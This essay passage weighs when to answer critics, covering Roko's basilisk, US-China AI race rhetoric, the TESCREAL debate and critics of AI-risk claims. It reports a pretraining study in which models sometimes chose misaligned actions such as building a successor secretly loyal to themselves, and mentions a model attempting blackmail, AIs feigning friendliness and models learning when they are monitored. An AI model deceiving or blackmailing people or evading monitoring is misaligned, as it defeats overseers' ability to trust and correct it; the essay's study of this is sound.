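Eliezer Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was right. He had been afraid that some variant of it might work, and he saw no reason to take that risk when he thought nobody would benefit from hearing one. He was reluctant even to explain the argument's flaws, in case somebody used the explanation to fix them.

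### Who explained the basilisk instead

When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's argument, he also deleted the replies of people who had found it unconvincing. These users were best placed to explain that they didn't believe in the basilisk, but for years they couldn't do so on their own site.

After the ban, it was outsiders who explained the basilisk. An editor at RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. RationalWiki became the main source on the subject, and described the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager that people used to encourage donations. Bensinger points out that nobody has produced an example of this, but other websites repeated the claim. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, without establishing how many of them believed in it.

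The popular webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk the same year. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, one user noticed that people who googled the term would find RationalWiki's article first. Another argued that Yudkowsky had no right to complain about this, because he had stopped people from learning about the idea on LessWrong.

Critics thought the ban was both clumsy and revealing. Their inference resembled Musk's about Hotez but had better grounds. LessWrong was a site for arguing about strange ideas, and most outsiders learned of its rule against dangerous ones only when Yudkowsky applied it to this one. His own comment treated blackmail by a distant AI as something to take precautions against. The ban therefore showed that he took such ideas seriously, but it showed very little about the other users, who had mostly rejected the argument before he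 deleted it.

People often cite the episode as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Bensinger agrees that the ban backfired. He thinks Yudkowsky shouldn't have scolded Roko on a public thread if it seemed possible to repair Roko's argument, and that if it didn't, banning the topic was a poor way to teach people to be careful with information that really is dangerous.

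One commenter on Bensinger's post objected that we hear about censorship only when it fails. If moderators delete 1,000 posts and ten of the deletions cause a scandal, outsiders will know only about those ten failures, although the other 990 deletions worked. The commenter cited a Reddit forum on technology where a bot removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed, and a man who posted on Reddit for three years without realising that nobody could see his comments. Another user replied that you can learn little from such extreme cases about what usually happens.

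The basilisk case therefore can't show how often suppression backfires. It is better evidence about conspicuous suppression, since Yudkowsky shouted at Roko in public and then deleted a post that people had already read. If he had ignored the post, the rebuttals below it would have stayed up, and outsiders would have had no mystery to investigate. The idea might have become famous anyway, because a machine that tortures people for not donating makes a good story. But the case gives hardly any reason to think declining to reply would have spread it.

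By the time of the comic, LessWrong's users disagreed about whether any response would help. Yudkowsky had written twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki in a Reddit discussion where nobody had mentioned it, and one user thought he should have stayed out. Others wanted a calm page on LessWrong that explained the idea and admitted the mistake, and one suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money. Another doubted that Yudkowsky could win, because critics would accuse him of hiding something if he kept quiet and would get what they wanted if he answered. LessWrong eventually lifted the ban and published a wiki page on the subject, which advises anyone who has truly hazardous information to be careful about visibly suppressing it.

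### The story of a race with China

The basilisk was supposed to harm the people who heard about it, but talk of an AI race between the United States and China could harm people who never hear it, if governments act on it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both the race story and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance and making conflict more likely. They also discussed how researchers could respond, and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

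A game like the one between the two broadcasters shows how talk alone could start a race. Two countries each decide whether to develop AI cautiously or to race. Each gets 3 points if both are cautious and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the cautious country gets 0. Suppose one country thinks there is a probability p that the other will race. Then its expected scores are:

- caution: 3(1 − p)
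- racing: 2(1 − p) + p

Caution is better as long as p is below 50%. A speech that raises p from 40% to 60% would therefore make a cautious country race, which would give its rival good reason to race too.

But suppose racing alone is worth 4 points, because the winner gains lasting power over the loser. Then racing is better whatever the other country does, and talk makes no difference. Much of the disagreement about the race story is over which of these situations the two countries are in.

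Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive advantage. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. If the party hadn't done so by 2024, a widely read American essay about beating it might have contributed to that change. Aschenbrenner could reply that China would have noticed anyway.

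Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, now calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The Transformer article, which draws on research he co-wrote, gives several reasons for calling the race a fiction. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on putting AI to use across industry. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

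However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, though their companies invest far less than their American rivals. It therefore seems fair to call a crash programme run by the Chinese state a fiction, but less fair to say the same of competition between companies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had themselves written that race talk partly reflected real changes in strategy.

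### A story that critics did answer

Critics have publicly challenged the race story. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated its warning but conceded that, in practice, a race had long been under way. A Lawfare piece argues that the race framing rewards speed over caution, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company in a market keep it. *Analysing the US China AI cold war narrative* summarises other critics' objections that the story exaggerates China's abilities and benefits technology firms and defence contractors. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) is an anthology of essays questioning the metaphor.

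*Yellow Techno-Peril* reports that talk of an AI arms race became increasingly prominent over five years despite the warnings. It also argues that the arms race story draws on old racial fears about China.

People who promoted the race story often had far more money and political access than its critics. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that America had to win the "AI War". When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan.

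US officials have used the same language for years to support different policies. From October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Yet David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. If officials can use this language to justify both withholding chips and selling them, it can't by itself explain either policy.

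Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still used competitive language in spring 2026, when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report from the same period that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

Critics had been publishing their objections since 2018, so they did not lose this argument by staying silent. Their objections may have had some effect, since nobody knows how popular the story would have become without them. But most of the critics named here wrote for academics and policy specialists, while Wang bought space in a newspaper that politicians read. Like Hotez's books, the critics' replies may have missed the audience that mattered most.

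The critics also have the framing problem that Ecker and colleagues noticed with the carbon tax, because almost everything they write has "race" in the title. They could avoid it by comparing AI to something that nobody thinks of as a race, as China's main economic planning body does with the steam engine and electricity. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses cars, pointing out that no part of American car policy is about winning a race against China. These comparisons won't persuade Aschenbrenner, who thinks that AI, unlike cars, is a race.

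*Most Technologies Aren't Races* also suggests that some people picked up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists, who hope technology will radically change human life, without noticing the assumptions behind it. One was that unsafe AI might destroy humanity, so a careful developer would need to finish before a careless one. If so, people worried about AI helped popularise a phrase that others now use to argue against safety rules.

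### Whether stories about bad AI teach AI to be bad

Warnings about AI might also be self-fulfilling in a more literal way. A large language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might draw on those descriptions. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers don't want.

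In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The AIs in one version's documents behaved badly, and those in the other's behaved well.

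The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none to match the second set.

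| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. It cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the first set of questions, compared with 14 for removal. Doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone.

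The bad examples did less damage than feared. They raised the score by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first answer, would score 50%. A score of 51% could therefore mean that the bad examples left the model with no clear preference, rather than a preference for behaving badly.

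It's also hard to say how much harm ordinary stories about bad AI do. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text, including neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement from 45% to 31% can't be attributed solely to removing the bad stories.

Many of the good examples described an AI that considered the misaligned action and decided against it, and explained why. In that respect they were more like rebuttals than like Lepoutre's positive counterspeech, which leaves the falsehood out. The filtered model was trained on almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations, and Tice and colleagues think it probably lacked information about the considerations involved.

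Before releasing a model, developers normally train it further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matching questions, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen good examples. The model that had seen bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But bad examples added near the end of the initial training could leave the finished model worse.

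Good examples also worked when they were added late. A model given them only in the last 1% of its initial training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after the further training, compared with 13.2% for a model given them throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These models were much weaker than the leading ones, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting. Each training run was also too expensive to repeat, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gap between 45% and 9% is probably too large to be chance, but it could still be smaller in a model with more extensive safety training.

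Even if the results hold for larger models, they give individual writers little reason to keep quiet. An essay of about 4,000 words might be 5,000 tokens long, or one part in 100 million of the main training text. The researchers added around a million times as much text about bad AI and moved one score by six points. Other people may copy and discuss an influential essay, which would multiply its effect, but not publishing it would also deprive human readers of the warning. A developer can filter the essay out or add better examples without asking anyone to stop writing.

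Tice and colleagues do see a case for removing some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A model that had read them might be able to tell when someone was watching. Good examples might make the model less inclined to deceive anyone, but they wouldn't make it forget how the monitoring works.

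## AI-risk advocates and the critics they chose to ignore

People who warn about AI have also had to decide whether to answer attacks on themselves. One attack uses the acronym TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined in 2023 for seven sets of ideas that they think lie behind the race to build AGI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. In the same year, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the forum's community had let the term spread by ignoring Torres. This was a version of the ceding argument, and the term has now been around long enough to test that argument roughly.

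### What the acronym stands for

*TESCREAL*, a page from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, lists the seven names. The descriptions below mostly follow Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

| Name | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should free people from the limits of body, mind and lifespan |
| Extropianism | A 1990s movement that took AI, mind uploading and life on other planets seriously |
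| Singularitarianism | AI will surpass human intelligence, and people should help that happen |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with their technology |
| Rationalism | The community around LessWrong, which tries to reason better about big questions |
| Effective altruism | Careful reasoning should decide how people do good |
| Longtermism | Improving the distant future is a key moral priority |

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces Gebru and Torres's paper with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They answer that the values behind this goal descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Transhumanism is the link because Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Gebru and Torres think the racism and contempt for disabled people in eugenics survive in its successors.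 They also think people who believe utopia or extinction is at stake will excuse the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and damage to the environment.

The paper also makes an engineering argument. Nobody can properly test a system for safety without knowing what it is for, so Gebru and Torres consider an "unscoped" system like AGI inherently unsafe. This argument doesn't depend on the history involving Huxley. That history is evidence about the people who want AGI, but it can't show that their beliefs about AGI are false.

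The acronym covers both "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres calls their disagreement a family dispute, but told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave humanity disempowered and eliminated. On that point Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to the accelerationists, so AI-risk advocates who dismiss the whole paper as abuse also dismiss some conclusions they agree with.

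### Ceding the court of public opinion

The forum member, who posts as JWS, wrote soon after the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI. JWS had hoped that people worried about extinction would form a coalition with researchers who study AI's present harms. Instead, hostility between the two groups was growing on Twitter, and JWS thought it came almost entirely from the researchers.

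According to JWS, EA's main strategy towards Torres had been to ignore their work, and as a result Torres was publishing in notable outlets and gaining influence among AI ethics researchers. JWS argued that people working on AI risk were "ceding the court of public opinion" by not responding, and compared this to a game in which one player keeps cooperating while the other keeps cheating.

JWS suggested calling out bullying, so that people who silently disliked it would realise they weren't alone. JWS also thought EA members should find out which criticisms persuade neighbouring fields, correct misunderstandings for the sake of people reading along, and answer Torres publicly. In the most severe cases they might even sue, for example over false accusations of eugenics.

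Another forum member explained why a lawsuit would probably fail. JWS had objected that Gebru insinuated that William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded EA, was a eugenicist. MacAskill thinks that if a child conceived now would have terrible migraines, the woman should wait a few weeks and have a different child. Most people would find this harmless, but some definitions of eugenics cover it. The forum member thought that calling MacAskill a eugenicist without explanation was misleading and unfair, but not libel. A public reply could have made this distinction and let readers judge whether the word fitted.

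JWS also accused Torres of consistently acting in bad faith. The other member thought motivated reasoning was more likely than conscious lying, but later became a little less sure. Torres gives a different account. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and embraced transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about AI alongside some of its biggest names, and they now call themself an "ardent apostate". Torres told Religion News Service that whether their approach is polemical is in the eye of the beholder, and that such a dangerous and powerful movement is a good reason to be upset. If this account is true, Torres's professed purpose is their real one, so even refusing to accept correction wouldn't amount to bad faith.

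Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks the silence had less to do with strategy. He told Religion News Service that if few scholars had engaged seriously with the TESCREAL idea, it was because Gebru and Torres attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Some of the people JWS wanted to hear from may have stayed quiet because replying was unpleasant, and a different strategy would not have changed that.

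### Three answers to JWS

One forum member wondered whether loud critics mattered, because they doubted that anyone impressed by mockery was likely to become useful to the movement. They thought people who care about the world and think carefully would eventually find better sources. That may be true of future researchers, but JWS was worried about public opinion, and a movement that wants laws on AI needs the support of voters and officials who will never study the subject carefully.

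King's LessWrong post *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* recommended kindness. He thought more arguments about AI would achieve little, because the critics were judging AI-risk advocates as a social group and weren't interested in those arguments. He also thought the two sides wanted much the same things and disagreed mainly about how likely superhuman AI is. King wrote to Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, praising a publication by each and expressing regret at how harshly some people in his community had treated them. He invited readers to send similar messages and to take part openly in work on AI bias.

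Goodwill takes little effort and might make a later conversation easier. But a private letter to Gebru doesn't reach anyone who has just read about TESCREAL in a newspaper. King also observed that many of the critics feared for their physical safety, and they might not welcome many emails from strangers in the community they fear.

The member who had defended MacAskill thought Torres understood the philosophy reasonably well and sometimes identified real weaknesses. Correcting misrepresentations makes people like you more only if your real views don't offend them. Some prominent people in AI safety hold a moral theory which implies, at least on paper, that a small chance of creating vast numbers of happy digital people could justify a large risk of catastrophe. Someone who answers Torres in public is likely to be asked whether they believe that.

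Saying nothing about such views has drawbacks too. Another LessWrong user noticed that campaigners tend to avoid hard questions, such as what values a superintelligent AI should have. Outsiders who notice this assume a sinister reason and start "painting their own monsters into that void". The user thought hostile critics had done this first, but now saw sincere critics doing it as well. Musk made the same inference about Hotez, but it is more plausible here because people who write constantly about superintelligence have presumably thought about what it should do.

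AI-risk advocates did reply quickly to a more serious accusation. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a young man who had described himself as an "AI safetyist". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". When someone commits violence in a movement's name, the movement's silence can easily be taken for approval, so advocates had little to gain from ignoring Andreessen.

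### Whether silence spread the word

The acronym TESCREAL caught on quickly. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) listed the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat among the outlets that had used or investigated it by 15 June 2023. Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. A few months of silence about a new word can hardly explain how quickly it spread. But JWS also meant EA's earlier silence about Torres. Better replies in those years might have made editors more sceptical, though nobody can check that now.

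Scholars also took up the term. First Monday published Gebru and Torres's paper in April 2024, and Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarised it for readers interested in AI ethics. Neşe Devenot applied the term outside AI, to the wealthy promoters of psychedelic drugs. Others cited the paper but warned that critics of AGI may treat their targets as more alike than they are. By May 2026 the term had featured in a documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*, and Torres had written a forthcoming entry on it for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia. In August, The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) discussed Torres's claim that TESCREAL beliefs form a "secular religion".

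As JWS predicted, the word kept spreading, even though some people answered. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory in June 2023. A year later the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan published a long criticism, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in Asterisk, a magazine with links to EA. Brennan objects to putting Andreessen in the same group as people who fear AI. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while they think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had apparently been in league with cosmists without ever having met one.

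These replies may have slowed the word's spread, but there is no way to know what would have happened without them. They did give journalists somebody to quote on the other side. Religion News Service included objections from Brennan and Lazar when it covered the subject in 2026. But the headline was still Torres's question, whether a secular religion was propelling the AI race, so Brennan had gotten the objections heard without changing what the discussion was about.

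Several other things could explain the word's success:

- Gebru was already well known. TIME explained the acronym to general readers in an article about her and her institute.
- Its inventors had their own outlet. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was curating the magazine's series on modern eugenics.
- The news kept supplying material, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, and the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman.
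- Torres writes a great deal, as JWS acknowledged.

No reply from EA would have removed any of these, but a reply could have changed what readers thought of the word "TESCREAL" when they came across it. Nobody has measured this. Researchers could do so fairly easily by showing some people an article about TESCREAL and others the same article followed by Brennan's criticism.

The spread of a word also doesn't show that its inventors are winning. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that mainstream discussion treats as settled fact the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, and ignores the stranger beliefs behind it. Her example is SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 with a pitch that relied heavily on AGI arriving soon. In November, Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, was still asking whether the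 story of a godlike AI that will save or destroy humanity was a marketing scheme. This suggests that the critics didn't think they had won over the public by then.

### What bad criticism does to its readers

Most of this debate concerns how a reply affects other people, but one writer on the EA Forum worried about how it affects the person replying. Very poor criticism is stressful and tempting to mock, and she noticed that spending time on it made her own position feel like the virtuous one, because the people attacking it were so plainly wrong. She became quicker to dismiss later arguments that sounded similar, and began to merge different critics into one imaginary opponent and to expect all criticism to be useless.

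Hearing a weak version of a sound criticism can make people resist stronger versions. This is the inoculation that Cepollaro and colleagues recommend, but here it builds resistance to a sound argument. An AI-risk advocate who has read a hundred tweets about eugenics may be less willing to consider the point about untestable systems. One commenter suggested that this also happens with AI-risk advocates' own arguments, and that people who first meet them in a third-hand version or an unconvincing film later won't look at more careful work.

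The writer advised people to read less bad criticism, stop sharing it for amusement, and look for good criticism instead. If a polemic contains a worthwhile point, somebody can restate it in a form that is easier to discuss. She based this mostly on her own experience, and acknowledged that people will be tempted to label frightening criticism as bad. Her advice was for people who want to improve their work, and she accepted that someone defending a project may have to answer bad critics at length. JWS could agree with nearly all of this, since a movement needs a few people to answer Torres but the rest can work on other things.

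### Looking for an argument to answer

Some critics of AI-risk advocates say they would like to engage but can't find a definite argument. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They wanted to respond, but found "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that everyone in AI safety accepts. They settled on the nearest thing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

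The book argues that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports this with parables and hardly any research. Its online appendix lists real misbehaviour, including a model that attempted blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, so these cases are evidence against the claim that AIs will have alien preferences.

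Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, which has fairly predictable results.

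The book also claims that humanity gets only one try, because safety methods that work on a weak AI must still work on the first one strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. That would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

Mechanize's founders mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain any observation. If an AI behaves well, it may be pretending. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They call the method closer to theology than science, but say it would be unfair to dismiss the two men as religious leaders. Torres, Andreessen and Mechanize's founders agree on little else, but they have all compared AI-risk advocates to religious believers.

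The charge that the theory can't be tested seems inconsistent with another part of the essay, where Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely if ever catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory predicts that people would catch AIs doing this, people can test it, and the complaint should be that it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it makes this prediction, since they expect a weak AI trained to seem friendly to seem friendly.

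When somebody reposted the essay on the EA Forum, the first replies were mostly about what counts as evidence. One reader said that arguments about future AI have to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that critics dismiss laboratory demonstrations of it as artificial. Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous, and wished the essay had attacked a stronger version of the argument. But one reader, who knew Yudkowsky and Soares from podcasts, also wanted more evidence from them, and another thought such essays were necessary because so many people in EA believe the book.

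Barnett and colleagues solved part of JWS's problem by choosing one prominent text and quoting it at length. Readers could check whether they had represented it fairly, which is much harder when the target is "the AI safety community" or seven ideologies. But anyone who fears AI for different reasons can say the essay doesn't apply to them, as the reader who disliked the word "alien" more or less did. A movement without an agreed argument is difficult to refute, but its members can't complain much when critics answer the most famous of them.

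### Opponents who are trying to win

Torres and the founders of Mechanize at least argue for their own opinions. In 2026, EA Forum members disagreed about opponents who may not have been arguing for theirs. Political groups with money from the AI industry campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on AI safety.

One side of the forum argument said that the AI safety movement had helped create this conflict by seeking political influence. The other replied that companies with commercial reasons to avoid regulation were always going to resist it, and that the movement had merely given them something to organise against. On this view, the industry's campaigners choose their targets tactically, and looking for sincere grievances behind the attacks is too generous.

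The best evidence for that view was an advertisement accusing Bores of being too close to Palantir, a data-analysis company where he used to work. The campaign behind it received money from Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir. Lonsdale presumably doesn't think a connection with Palantir disqualifies anyone from public life. The campaigners evidently objected to Bores for some other reason, and no fact about his time at the company would have made them withdraw the accusation. That fits the definition of bad faith much better than anything Torres has said about their own motives, although one advertisement can't show that everyone who opposes AI regulation argues this way.

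But the accusation might still matter to a voter who dislikes Palantir and has no interest in AI. Even if the campaigners only want to win and aren't worth the time it would take to persuade them, that voter should still get an answer. Bores could explain what he did at the company, why he left, and who was paying for the criticism. Levy would approve of naming the funders, but Bores would still need to address the accusation itself, since it could be true whoever pays to spread it.

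Election results are a crude way to judge such replies. Duran wrote that voters in the November 2026 midterms had dealt a crushing blow to Silicon Valley's ambitions. Even if he is right nationally, people vote for many reasons, and the result can't show whether answering an advertisement about Palantir won or lost votes.

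## AI critics who decline the debate about very capable AI

Some of the critics whom AI-risk advocates ignored have also declined to debate very capable AI. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at Gebru's institute, often talk about AI, but they refuse to treat superintelligence or human extinction as a serious prospect. They think discussing either one advertises the AI companies' products and distracts people from harm the companies already do.

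### Why they reject the question

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Three days later the four responded in a statement on DAIR's website (2023).

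They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems can do and obscured companies' responsibility for what they build. They also thought the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and presented a story that benefited the institute's supporters.

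Bender and Hanna made a longer case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to the net.wars review *The AI Con* (2025), they think "doomers" frighten people with "fake scenarios" while "boosters" promise a benign machine intelligence, and both ignore what is happening now. Bender said in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that both groups believe AI is real, imminent and unstoppable, and disagree only about the outcome.

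The book opens with a 2023 forum at which Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, asked the participants for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. Hanna calls this the wrong question when people already use AI to make fake pornography and choose targets in war. Bender also objects to "citations to the future", in which a company excuses a product's faults by describing what later versions will do. She says nobody buys a car on that basis. This is a good point about purchases, but a law passed this year will apply to the AI of later years, so legislators have to do some forecasting.

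Eye also quotes the book's argument that people who care about humanity's future ought to be fighting climate change, yet there is a rush to build larger models that use more energy. This applies to the companies but hardly to the people who signed the 2023 letter, who were asking the companies to stop training larger models.

### Whether fear sells AI

The charge that warnings about AI are advertising is easiest to believe when an AI company issues them. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a similar complaint about Mythos, which Anthropic had presented as unusually dangerous. He thought the model might be little more than the company's earlier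 Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a few tests, and advised readers to discount nearly everything AI companies claim until somebody independent has checked it.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, did test whether Mythos improved on Opus 4.6. It estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Opus 4.6 managed about 12 hours. For Mythos, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Mythos therefore seems to have been an improvement, though this test doesn't measure how dangerous it was.

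An accurate warning could still work as an advertisement. Hanna says AI hype relies on fear of missing out, such as a manager's fear that competitors will leave the firm behind. A warning that AI will soon be frighteningly powerful might put off the public and still attract corporate customers and investors. Nobody seems to have measured whether such warnings have this effect. Researchers could show managers an article about AI causing human extinction or one about biased software, then ask how capable they think AI is, whether they would buy it and whether they want it regulated.

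The companies' political spending is some evidence against the charge. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group with $100 million, planned to spend millions on the 2026 congressional elections, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*, and industry money also paid for the campaign against Bores. If talk of catastrophe were simply good for business, companies would have little reason to fight politicians who act on it. But a company may like sounding powerful and still dislike the laws that such talk leads to.

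The charge that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms depends on whether attention is limited. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, all on present harms. Adding five stories about extinction would leave coverage of present harms unchanged, but replacing five of the ten would halve it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, argues that concern about extinction probably hasn't distracted people from current harms, although most of the forum's readers would prefer that conclusion.

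Bender and Hanna's own examples suggest that the distraction is limited. Schumer held nine forums, and by Bender's count one of them was entirely about extinction. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) are dismayed by a panel on AI's "existential threat" that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in late April 2026. Hanna complained that he mentioned jobs and data centres only in passing. But he had evidently addressed such issues elsewhere. Bender and Hanna's guest, Nathalie Maréchal, had been to a press conference he held with union leaders a few weeks earlier, and she thought he was "really on point" apart from a few phrases about doom.

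He also cited Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers. Hanna said they had "gotten lost in the sauce". If so, they are mistaken, but someone would have to show what is wrong with their argument. Calling their warnings good publicity for AI companies doesn't show that the warnings are false.

### The charge that the left has abdicated

Kagan-Kans (2026) used the ceding argument against people who think like Bender. In *The left is missing out on AI*, he argued in February that the American left had refused to engage seriously with AI and so had ceded the debate to the right. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*, an earlier LessWrong post about an article in the socialist magazine, made much the same argument from within the left, warning that the left was "giving up a chance to shape a technology" that could remake society.

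Kagan-Kans quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which all describe chatbots as machines that predict or rearrange words. The writer Cory Doctorow calls them "spicy autocomplete". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender's parrots, and thinks most people who repeat it don't realise it began as a philosophical claim about meaning.

Kagan-Kans objects that "it only predicts the next word" describes how a model works but doesn't show how much it can do. To predict words well across many subjects, a model may have to build some representation of the things the words describe. Developers also use other kinds of training, which reward answers that people prefer or teach the model to work through a problem in steps. Kagan-Kans compares the argument to pointing out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is correct but doesn't show how much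 heat the gas traps.

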